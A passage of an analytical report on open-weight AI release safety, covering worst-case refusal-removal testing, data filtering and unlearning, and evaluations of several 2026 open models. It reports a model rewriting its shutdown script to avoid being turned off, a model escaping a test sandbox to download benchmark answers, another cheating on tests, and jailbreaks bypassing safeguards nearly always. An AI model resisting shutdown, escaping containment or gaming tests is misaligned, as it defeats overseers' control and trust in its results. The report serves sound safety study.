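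- Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might escape human control, such as scheming, sabotage, or behaving differently when it recognises a test.

None of them found capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allowed. Where safeguards were the issue, none found protections meaningfully weaker than those models had.

Thinking Machines tested the worst case last, by fine-tuning both models to comply with harmful requests and running the weapons and cybersecurity tests on these "helpful-only" variants. It found that the variants gave an attacker no new help and remained comparable to open models already available to download. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

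This is a weaker test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals but doesn't describe adding the specialised training in biology or hacking that a serious attacker might use. That may not have mattered much, since removing refusals accounted for a good part of the gain in OpenAI's biology study and specialised training added little in cybersecurity. More importantly, neither the company's post nor its model card gives scores for the helpful-only variants, so readers can't check the claim that they are "comparable".

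The model card gives scores for the intact model. On FORTRESS, a safety test that includes adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. That difference matters to a business choosing a model for a customer helpline, but not to an attacker who intends to remove the refusals.

### Small steps that add up

Both release decisions relied on marginal risk, the measure NTIA applied to open models in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases societal risk", meaning how much greater the risk is with the release than it would have been without it. This comparison makes good sense for a single release.

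Limiting the risk that each release may add has a weakness when many developers apply the limit one after another. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in a given year is 1%, and that developers agree to publish a model only if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk from everything already available. Five developers publish two models a year each, and every model adds exactly 0.2 points. All ten releases in the first year pass, and the risk reaches 3%. Ten more pass in the second year, and it reaches 5%. The rule would have forbidden a single model that raised the risk from 1% to 5%, since that increase is twenty times the limit, but the public faces the same risk either way.

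Something similar happened on a small scale while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. SecureBio used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its baseline because it was the most capable open model at the time, and found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The case for release became stronger within weeks, although gpt-oss itself had not changed. A year later, Thinking Machines could point to much more capable open models when it argued that Inkling added little.

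None of these decisions is foolish on its own, but no one is responsible for the total risk. In the example, the last developer to hold back would prevent only 0.2 points of risk, not the full four, and would give up all the benefits of its model.

One reply is to count cumulatively from a fixed starting date. If developers in the example allowed one extra percentage point in total, five releases would pass and the sixth would not. But the developers, some in rival countries, would have to jointly track a quantity that nobody can measure precisely, and each would have a reason to publish early, before the allowance ran out. Tse and colleagues ask only that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed what they should be willing to release.

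A fixed ceiling is more practical. A developer decides not to publish any model that can do certain things, regardless of what people can already download. It only has to test its own model, and the limit stays the same whether capabilities increase in one large step or twenty small ones. Tse and colleagues propose such "red lines" for biological threats, cyberattacks and other dangers, and would suspend the release of any model that crosses one. OpenAI's High level also worked as a ceiling for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues recommend weighing absolute risk alongside marginal risk because a series of releases could otherwise gradually reach that level.

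Ceilings have drawbacks too. If a competitor publishes a model above the ceiling, a developer that respects it loses customers and makes the world only slightly safer. A ceiling may also need to move. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be acceptable in a society with good defences and unacceptable in one without them. They're right, because a model that helps design a dangerous DNA sequence is less of a threat if every company that makes DNA to order screens its orders. But a developer that wants to publish can use the same argument to justify raising the ceiling. It would be safer for someone other than the developer to decide when defences have improved enough.

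Thinking Machines' published case for releasing Inkling doesn't set a level of danger that would rule out release. The company calls the finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or its ease of adaptation, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. These additions are sensible, but they also concern what Inkling adds to existing models. The company says that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, and that it plans to publish the conditions under which it would stop a release.

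### What the tests could not cover

A worst-case test may underestimate the true worst case, because it only measures the most harmful capabilities one team could produce in the time it had. In its model card, OpenAI therefore treats the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds. Attackers have no deadline, and they can apply future fine-tuning methods to weights that have already been released. Wallace and colleagues mention that their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown security holes in real software. They also did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

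Better software around the model could matter as much as better training. A model does more when software divides up its work, tracks progress and hands subtasks to other copies of the model. OpenAI used fairly simple software of this kind. It tried some improvements for cybersecurity, such as having the model propose several next steps and pick the best, and none raised scores by more than four percentage points. But more elaborate software has helped in other studies, and better software might fix the failures that held gpt-oss back, such as poor time management. Someone could build that software long after the release and use it with the old weights.

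The study did not cover attackers with more money. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result. People with few resources could then download the improved model, but OpenAI did not ask METR to consider that case. Tse and colleagues make the same point about removing safeguards. Once a capable team has done it and republished the weights, ordinary users don't need to know how. The difficulty of running a very large model such as Inkling at home limits this somewhat, but OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single data-centre chip.

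Even perfectly measured test scores would not establish how much real harm a model could cause. Most of OpenAI's biology questions were harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker would find difficult, and nobody measured whether novices with the altered model did better in a laboratory. The scores could therefore understate or overstate the risk. For example, a model that answers questions well may be of little use to someone without basic laboratory skills.

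A developer can reduce some of these problems by testing again. Tse and colleagues recommend a new test after any material change to a model's training data, training methods or tools. OpenAI instead applied its earlier worst-case result to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models later fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. It didn't repeat the study because their training had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That seems reasonable for a small change by the original developer. But other people make most changes to an open-weight model, and they have no duty to test anything. By then, a bad result would also come too late to stop the original release.

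### A decision about release, with a little design

Worst-case testing meets some of the requirements of secure by design. It follows the NCSC and CISA advice that developers attack their own models before release, and OpenAI did so with more effort than most attackers could manage. It can also help protect third parties, because a bad result can stop a release that would endanger them.

In both cases, however, the test informed a decision about whether to publish a finished model. OpenAI's final instructions to its reviewers covered additional evaluations and better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, but not mitigations, which an earlier draft had included. METR suggested one mitigation anyway, at low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. The reviewers improved the study but did not make the released model safer. Thinking Machines advises businesses that use Inkling to add their own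 filters and monitoring, which is good advice for honest businesses but leaves much of the security work to them.

Testing would contribute more to design if it started earlier. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate, before training, how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards than with them. They cite evidence that this difference grows with the size of the model, so the estimate could influence how large a model to build. It could also influence what to leave out of the training data, which a later section covers. Before running the test, a developer could also decide what result would stop a release, and publish that decision. METR asked OpenAI for roughly this in 2025, and it would take very little effort compared with the test itself.

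## Deep Ignorance: removing dangerous knowledge before release

Worst-case testing shows how dangerous a finished model could become. A developer can also act earlier by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This is security by design because the protection is part of the weights and doesn't depend on a provider to maintain it. Fine-tuning easily removes a refusal because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share, whereas an attacker has to supply any knowledge the model never learned.

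O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and AISI. The filtered models contained much less of this knowledge, were about as good at other things, and took far longer to retrain to regain it than models protected in other ways. But the retraining was still fairly cheap, and filtering may not work for hacking.

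### The filter and the models

A modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read, so O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. For the first stage, they had a language model compile a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. The filter then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set.

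In the second stage, a small language model judged the documents that the first stage had flagged. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell dangerous biology from everything else. This stage restores harmless documents, such as a news story about a hospital outbreak that uses the word "pathogen" several times but doesn't explain how to make one. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83% as much computing power as training a model.

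O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The last 50 billion came from a final phase with more instructional and specialist text. One model got unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8% of the main data and 9% of the final phase. For the "weak filter" model, they filtered the main data the same way but used both stages in the final phase, which removed 5% of it. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so differences between them should come from its content.

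O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. The questions are fairly harmless in themselves, but a model's answers indicate whether it knows the field. A model could score 46% just by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

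| Model | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version of the test, but scored roughly ten points above chance on multiple choice. That margin could reflect some remaining knowledge or just an ability to rule out implausible answers. Filtering barely changed the models' general ability.

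### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best protections added after training had withstood. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of text.

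Filtering also benefits honest users. In Deep Ignorance, fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless text unrelated to biology did not increase their dangerous knowledge. A law firm that fine-tunes such a model on its contracts is therefore unlikely to undo the protection by accident, as it might if the model had only been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is modest in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that restoring the lost ability would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data.

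The main obstacle to restoring the filtered knowledge through retraining may be data. Creating the WMDP tests and the accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that genuinely dangerous material could be much harder to assemble. The filter would therefore stop an amateur with a rented computer but not a well-funded team of biologists. As with refusals, a team that republished its retrained model would undo the protection for everyone.

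### What a filter leaves open

The most important limit is that a model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had a summary of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding a second protection after training made the models worse at using such summaries, but no combination of protections withstood every attack the researchers tried.

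How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. But finding the right paper takes skill. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether a large model with a search tool does worse on complicated real tasks when it lacks knowledge of the field.

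Filtering also does little about behaviour that doesn't depend on precise facts. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A model can learn a laboratory technique only from the few documents that explain it, but it can produce rude text using words it learned anywhere.

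The experiment was also limited. Even the unfiltered model had rather little knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on the original test. The term list and the text for the attacks came from the same collection of documents, so it's unclear how well the filter would catch dangerous biology that the collection doesn't cover. A developer might not discover a gap in the filter until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

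### Removing knowledge after training

Developers would much rather remove knowledge from a model they already have, which is called unlearning, than train a new one. RMU, one of the most common unlearning methods, changes the weights so that dangerous text produces scrambled activity inside the model while other text is processed much as before. Circuit breaking, the main alternative that O'Brien and colleagues tested, works in a similar way. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights to make those attempts less effective.

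These methods perform well until someone retrains the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking matched filtering on the ordinary tests and beat it on multiple choice, but fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid it. Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. The inventors of a method often report that it withstands thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers attack these methods, even the best last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. A step usually covers several examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The few methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

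A likely explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it. The same weights hold dangerous and ordinary knowledge, so a developer can't delete the dangerous knowledge without damaging the rest.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to avoid this problem by moving the dangerous knowledge before removing it. Many recent models contain hundreds of small sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Jin and colleagues add new experts to a finished model, train the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in them, and delete them before release. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, deleting these experts cut the WMDP-Bio score from 80.8% to 32.4%, while the score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only three points.

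Jin and colleagues also compared durability under ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. A version of Qwen3.5 treated with RMU recovered from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%, while the version with removable experts rose only to 42.8%. But they fine-tuned the full model before deleting the experts, so new dangerous knowledge could collect in the experts and be deleted with them. That helps a developer finishing its own model, but the result is much weaker evidence about what happens when a stranger fine-tunes the published version, which no longer has those experts.

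### Does filtering work better in larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than Inkling, which has 975 billion weights. Researchers have since studied how the effects of filtering change with model size, usually using a harmless subject as a proxy for a dangerous one.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related biology. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power when they filtered documents, and about a seven-thousandth when they filtered tokens. Both kinds of filtering had more effect in larger models.

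This makes sense because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can get from any text. A larger model also learns the details of each subject, and the filter withholds those details. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

It is less clear that the protection also becomes harder to undo. With a 1.8-billion-weight model, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to restore medical knowledge after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reported a much larger advantage than this for a document filter.

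Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, studied models that predict protein sequences instead of text. Developers of such models usually publish the weights, and some already filter viral sequences out of the training data as their main safeguard. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, more so in larger models, without harming their performance on other proteins. Undoing the filtering also cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion weights.

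Developers may be able to strengthen filtering by combining it with unlearning from the start. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to push the model away from medical text. At about one billion weights, an attacker then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone. This may still be very little protection, because the amount rose from 0.1 million tokens to only 2.1 million, or about 0.01% of the model's training data.

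*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that lacks information won't necessarily be slow to recover it, and that the advantage measured in *Deep Ignorance* may not come from the filtering. If this is right, filtered models still know less, but developers can't assume these models are hard to retrain.

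No public experiment has compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a frontier model. The closest case is gpt-oss, for which OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data. Casper and colleagues count this as an example of filtering that didn't work, but they can't say exactly why, since developers rarely publish how much data they removed. On the present evidence, I expect filtering at the frontier to noticeably reduce a model's dangerous knowledge and make an attack harder, but not to prevent one.

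### Biology and hacking

Biology suits filtering because much of it consists of experimental results that nobody can work out from first principles or from skill in other subjects. A developer can leave the write-ups of those experiments out of the training data.

Hacking seems different because a programmer who finds a flaw to fix it uses much the same skill as an attacker who finds it to exploit it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives coding as its example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because strong coding ability helps with both legitimate work and attacks. A developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that reads code well enough to find its security flaws.

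Some of the evidence from released models supports this view. gpt-oss struggled with OpenAI's hacking puzzles mostly because of general weaknesses. In the Firefox case, the public repairs available to GLM-5.3 contained the information it needed, so this was also the kind of task where filtering is least effective.

There is evidence on the other side. Jin and colleagues applied their removable experts to cybersecurity and cut Qwen3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to guessing, while its general-knowledge score fell by less than two points. Roland and colleagues trained models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language. Removing a module took away most of what it had added and left the rest of the model nearly intact.

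But neither experiment measured hacking. Jin and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions, and their tests of general ability covered knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics but not programming. Roland and colleagues took their cybersecurity data from research papers and measured how well the models predicted similar papers. A model could do badly on both measures and still be able to break into a computer. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

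A better argument for separation is that expert hacking may require special data. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers the objection that training an expert hacker is unusually hard, partly because records of complex attacks on real systems are difficult to obtain. If so, developers could leave those records out of the training data. This argument was probably stronger when models were worse at programming. A model can also practise on deliberately vulnerable programs and learn from whether its attacks succeed, as gpt-oss did, without training on records of other attacks.

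I think developers can remove facts about known attacks but probably can't remove the ability to find new ones without making the model much worse at programming. Few customers would want such a model, and defenders would lose a tool for finding their own vulnerabilities. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to limit hacking risks mostly by deciding whether to publish, while for biology they can also make the model safer before release, though imperfectly.

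With removable modules, a developer could publish the model without the dangerous part and give approved users access to the full model through a service. Removable modules also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, the modules kept more of the unwanted knowledge out of the rest of the model than filtering did, because knowledge from unlabelled examples tended to collect in the right module anyway.

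### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, grouped by five stages of a model's life cycle. They also checked what developers had written about each kind of safeguard for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025.

| Stage | Unsolved problems | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data | 6 of 10 |
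| Training methods | Making unlearning last; teaching false beliefs without side effects; stopping a model from using dangerous information it looks up | 0 of 10 |
| Evaluation | Agreeing on benchmarks; choosing which modifications to test; finding the attacks and defences that matter most; testing thousands of models | 1 of 10 |
| Staged deployment | Keeping withheld parts of a model secret; making divided models fast enough; making special hardware or encryption practical | 0 of 10 |
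| Provenance | Making watermarks last; tracing which models descend from which; proving how a model was trained | 0 of 10 |

A developer may use a safeguard without writing about it, so the last column reflects what developers disclose more than how safe their models are. The only model with a published evaluation under tampering was gpt-oss, but Inkling now has one too.

Teaching false beliefs means giving a model wrong information about a dangerous procedure so that the instructions it gives fail. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by adding AI-written false biology to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous-biology tests. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

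In this list, staged deployment covers technical ways to give people part of a model before releasing all of it. For example, some layers could run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The developer could then watch how people use the model and still change its release plans. But data must travel between the two computers for every token, which makes the model slow, and nobody knows how hard it would be for users to reconstruct the missing layers.

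Provenance tracking starts after release, when people have begun to alter and republish the model. It can't stop misuse, but it can help investigators trace a harmful model to its source and help a hospital check whether its model descends from a faulty one. Developers can watermark the weights with a hidden pattern that identifies the model, but ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other. Doing this for every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and people often merge several models, so a model can have more than one parent.

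Proof of training would be the most useful of these techniques for verifying filtering, because it could show cryptographically that a developer trained its model on the declared data and left certain material out. The dataset hash that the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee recommends can't show this. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights currently takes far too much computing power, so a hospital that wants a filtered model has to trust the developer's description or run its own tests.

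## DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: what tests of released models found

In 2026, government institutes, non-profits and security firms tested three of the strongest open-weight models, all Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro from April, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from July. The models' safeguards were easy to bypass or were never triggered, and the models could then complete much of a simulated cyberattack, though less reliably than the best closed models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since surpassed these models, but people who downloaded the older weights still have them.

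### How easily the safeguards gave way

Researchers at FAR.AI asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every direct request. They then tried three jailbreaks, each of which worked at least 99.6% of the time (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The slowest took about two and a half hours to prepare. The quickest took 15 minutes, because the researchers reused a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The success rates measure how often the model gave harmful answers, and don't establish that a novice could have acted on them.

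Two evaluations of GLM-5.2 seem to contradict each other. The model refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

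The likely explanation is how the testers framed their requests. CAISI's 30 requests each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that stated no bad purpose but involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security hole. A real attacker has no reason to announce bad intentions, so the ten tasks are probably the better guide to misuse.

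Refusing all such work protects third parties, but it also turns away people with a legitimate reason to ask, such as security professionals who build exploits to test their own systems. For example, Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were right.

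Safeguards also did little to slow the UK's testers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts. If someone ran a private copy of the model, no one but the user would see those retries.

All these results probably understate how easily someone with the weights could misuse the models. FAR.AI relied on prompts. CAISI left the built-in refusals in place and therefore calls its safeguard results a lower bound. OpenAI, by contrast, trained the refusals out of gpt-oss before measuring the model's capabilities.

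Built-in safeguards can still protect a model's users from attackers. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that GLM-5.2 processed, and none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that CAISI tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones. A hospital that runs GLM-5.2 gets this protection with the download and has no reason to remove it.

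### What the models could do

CAISI used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, to measure how well models turn known security holes into attacks. Each model receives 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the fix for each, and builds the most powerful exploits it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI had turned off the closed models' service-side safeguards to limit how much refusals lowered their scores.

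Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the strongest closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious outcome on the test is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

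The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a complete attack against The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American closed models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

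One success in ten is worrying because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. But a real network would probably be harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and was built with a route through it. On a real network, an early failure might alert defenders who could stop the next attempt.

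Low prices also make repeated attempts easier. AISI estimated that a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheap but the weakest of the three at hacking. CAISI (2026) put its overall ability about eight months behind the closed frontier, compared with about two by DeepSeek's own figures. AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. FAR.AI's near-perfect success rates are therefore less alarming than they would be for a stronger model.

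Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared an updated version from August with DeepSeek's April version, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the work but could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. The August version was below the strongest open and closed models in all five risk areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help someone troubleshoot laboratory work.

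AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because it was worried about the model's hacking ability.

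The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution, but the results for GLM-5.3 fit what others found with its predecessor.

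### Hosted and downloaded versions of the same model

Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's August version with and without additional guardrails, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a protected service and a plain download. The model broke safety rules much more often without the guardrails, but did at least as well as comparable open-weight models when it had them.

In a shutdown test, the model avoided being turned off by rewriting the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The rates in ordinary use could be higher or lower, because the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, particularly in this test. Concordia AI also found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, so it is still far from being a model that nobody can turn off.

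This failure mainly threatens honest users. In CISA's terms, it is a harm that the deployer doesn't want, so a clinic would keep a guardrail that prevented it. But the clinic has to know it needs one, and then choose, install and maintain it. DeepSeek could bundle suitable guardrails with the weights, which would bring the release closer to the safe defaults that secure by design calls for, even though an attacker would remove them.

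Guardrails also partly protected against jailbreaks. Concordia AI's attacks, which adapted to the model's responses, cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Where guardrails helped least, they recovered less than half of the points lost.

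Hosting a model makes it safer only if the provider uses the control that hosting gives it. FAR.AI carried out all three of its jailbreaks through DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek could have filtered requests, and the 15-minute jailbreak was already public for the previous model. Two of the three required more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat user has. A provider can withhold that control, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy has full control over the input.

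The way testers ran each model therefore affects what their results mean for someone with the weights:

| Testers | Model | How they ran it | Main limit for judging downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | DeepSeek's API | Used prompts only |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights on CAISI's servers | Left built-in refusals in place |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Hosted, before Moonshot published the weights | Ran only a few cyber tests |
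| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | API, with and without guardrails | Could not alter the weights |

The Kimi K3 assessment came out on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline to publish the weights. The institutes had already found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot went ahead with the release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to approve hosted and downloadable versions separately, under rules described in a later section.

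### Why a later fix doesn't reach old copies

A downloaded model can run without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot change it remotely and may not know who has it. On its own API, by contrast, DeepSeek began sending every request for V4 Pro to a newer and smaller model, V4.1 Flash, on September 14, 2026, and customers did not have to change any code (The AI Downside, *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash*, 2026). This did not affect copies of V4 Pro that other people were running, so someone who downloaded the April version can still use it with the jailbreak that FAR.AI tested.

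Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer than the April one, which helps people who update. An attacker can keep the April version or fine-tune the August one to remove its refusals. Old models become less attractive as better ones appear, but they keep their abilities. A model that could break into a poorly maintained hospital network in 2026 will still be able to in 2028 if the hospital hasn't fixed the network.

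Released weights are permanent, which makes flaws hard to fix but also protects honest users from unwanted changes. The AI Downside criticised DeepSeek's switch because it moved businesses to a model they had not tested for their own work. AISI says a real benefit of open weights is that providers can't alter or withdraw a model people depend on. Honest users can also deal with some flaws without new weights, by putting a filter in front of the model. The Next Web mentions Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

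### The Kimi K3 containment incident

In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. A configuration error had left an internet connection open while the firm was testing the model's defensive skills. Kimi K3 found the connection and downloaded the test's answers from the code-sharing site GitHub instead of working them out. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model did not attack anyone. The OECD's incident monitor, in *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), lists a plausible risk but no actual harm.

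Frontier Security and AISI disagree about the cause. Frontier, which had used AISI's free testing software, Inspect, blamed Inspect's network settings and Kimi K3's lack of internal restraint. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, AISI replied that Inspect's users are responsible for those settings. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) adds that AISI sometimes allows internet access on purpose, to measure the most a model can do.

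The incident is weak evidence that Kimi K3 misbehaves more than other models, since Frontier warned that any capable model with similar tools would look for the same kind of leak. But it matters for people who download such models, because they have to build the sandbox themselves. A specialist security company got this wrong, and a small business could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

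It is also a reason to be careful with test scores, because a model that finds the answers online may look more skilled than it is. Concordia AI saw some tendency towards similar shortcuts in DeepSeek's model, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in some tests.

### Documented misuse

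There is much less public evidence of harm from open-weight models than of what they can do in tests. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) says that criminal and state-linked groups are trying to use both open-weight and proprietary models throughout their attacks. Callahan mentions that Unit 42, a threat-research team, documented attackers choosing DeepSeek because its guardrails were the weakest, but gives this only a sentence and doesn't say whether the attackers used DeepSeek's service or downloaded the model. The allegations about Chinese military use of Meta's models are older and concern much weaker systems.

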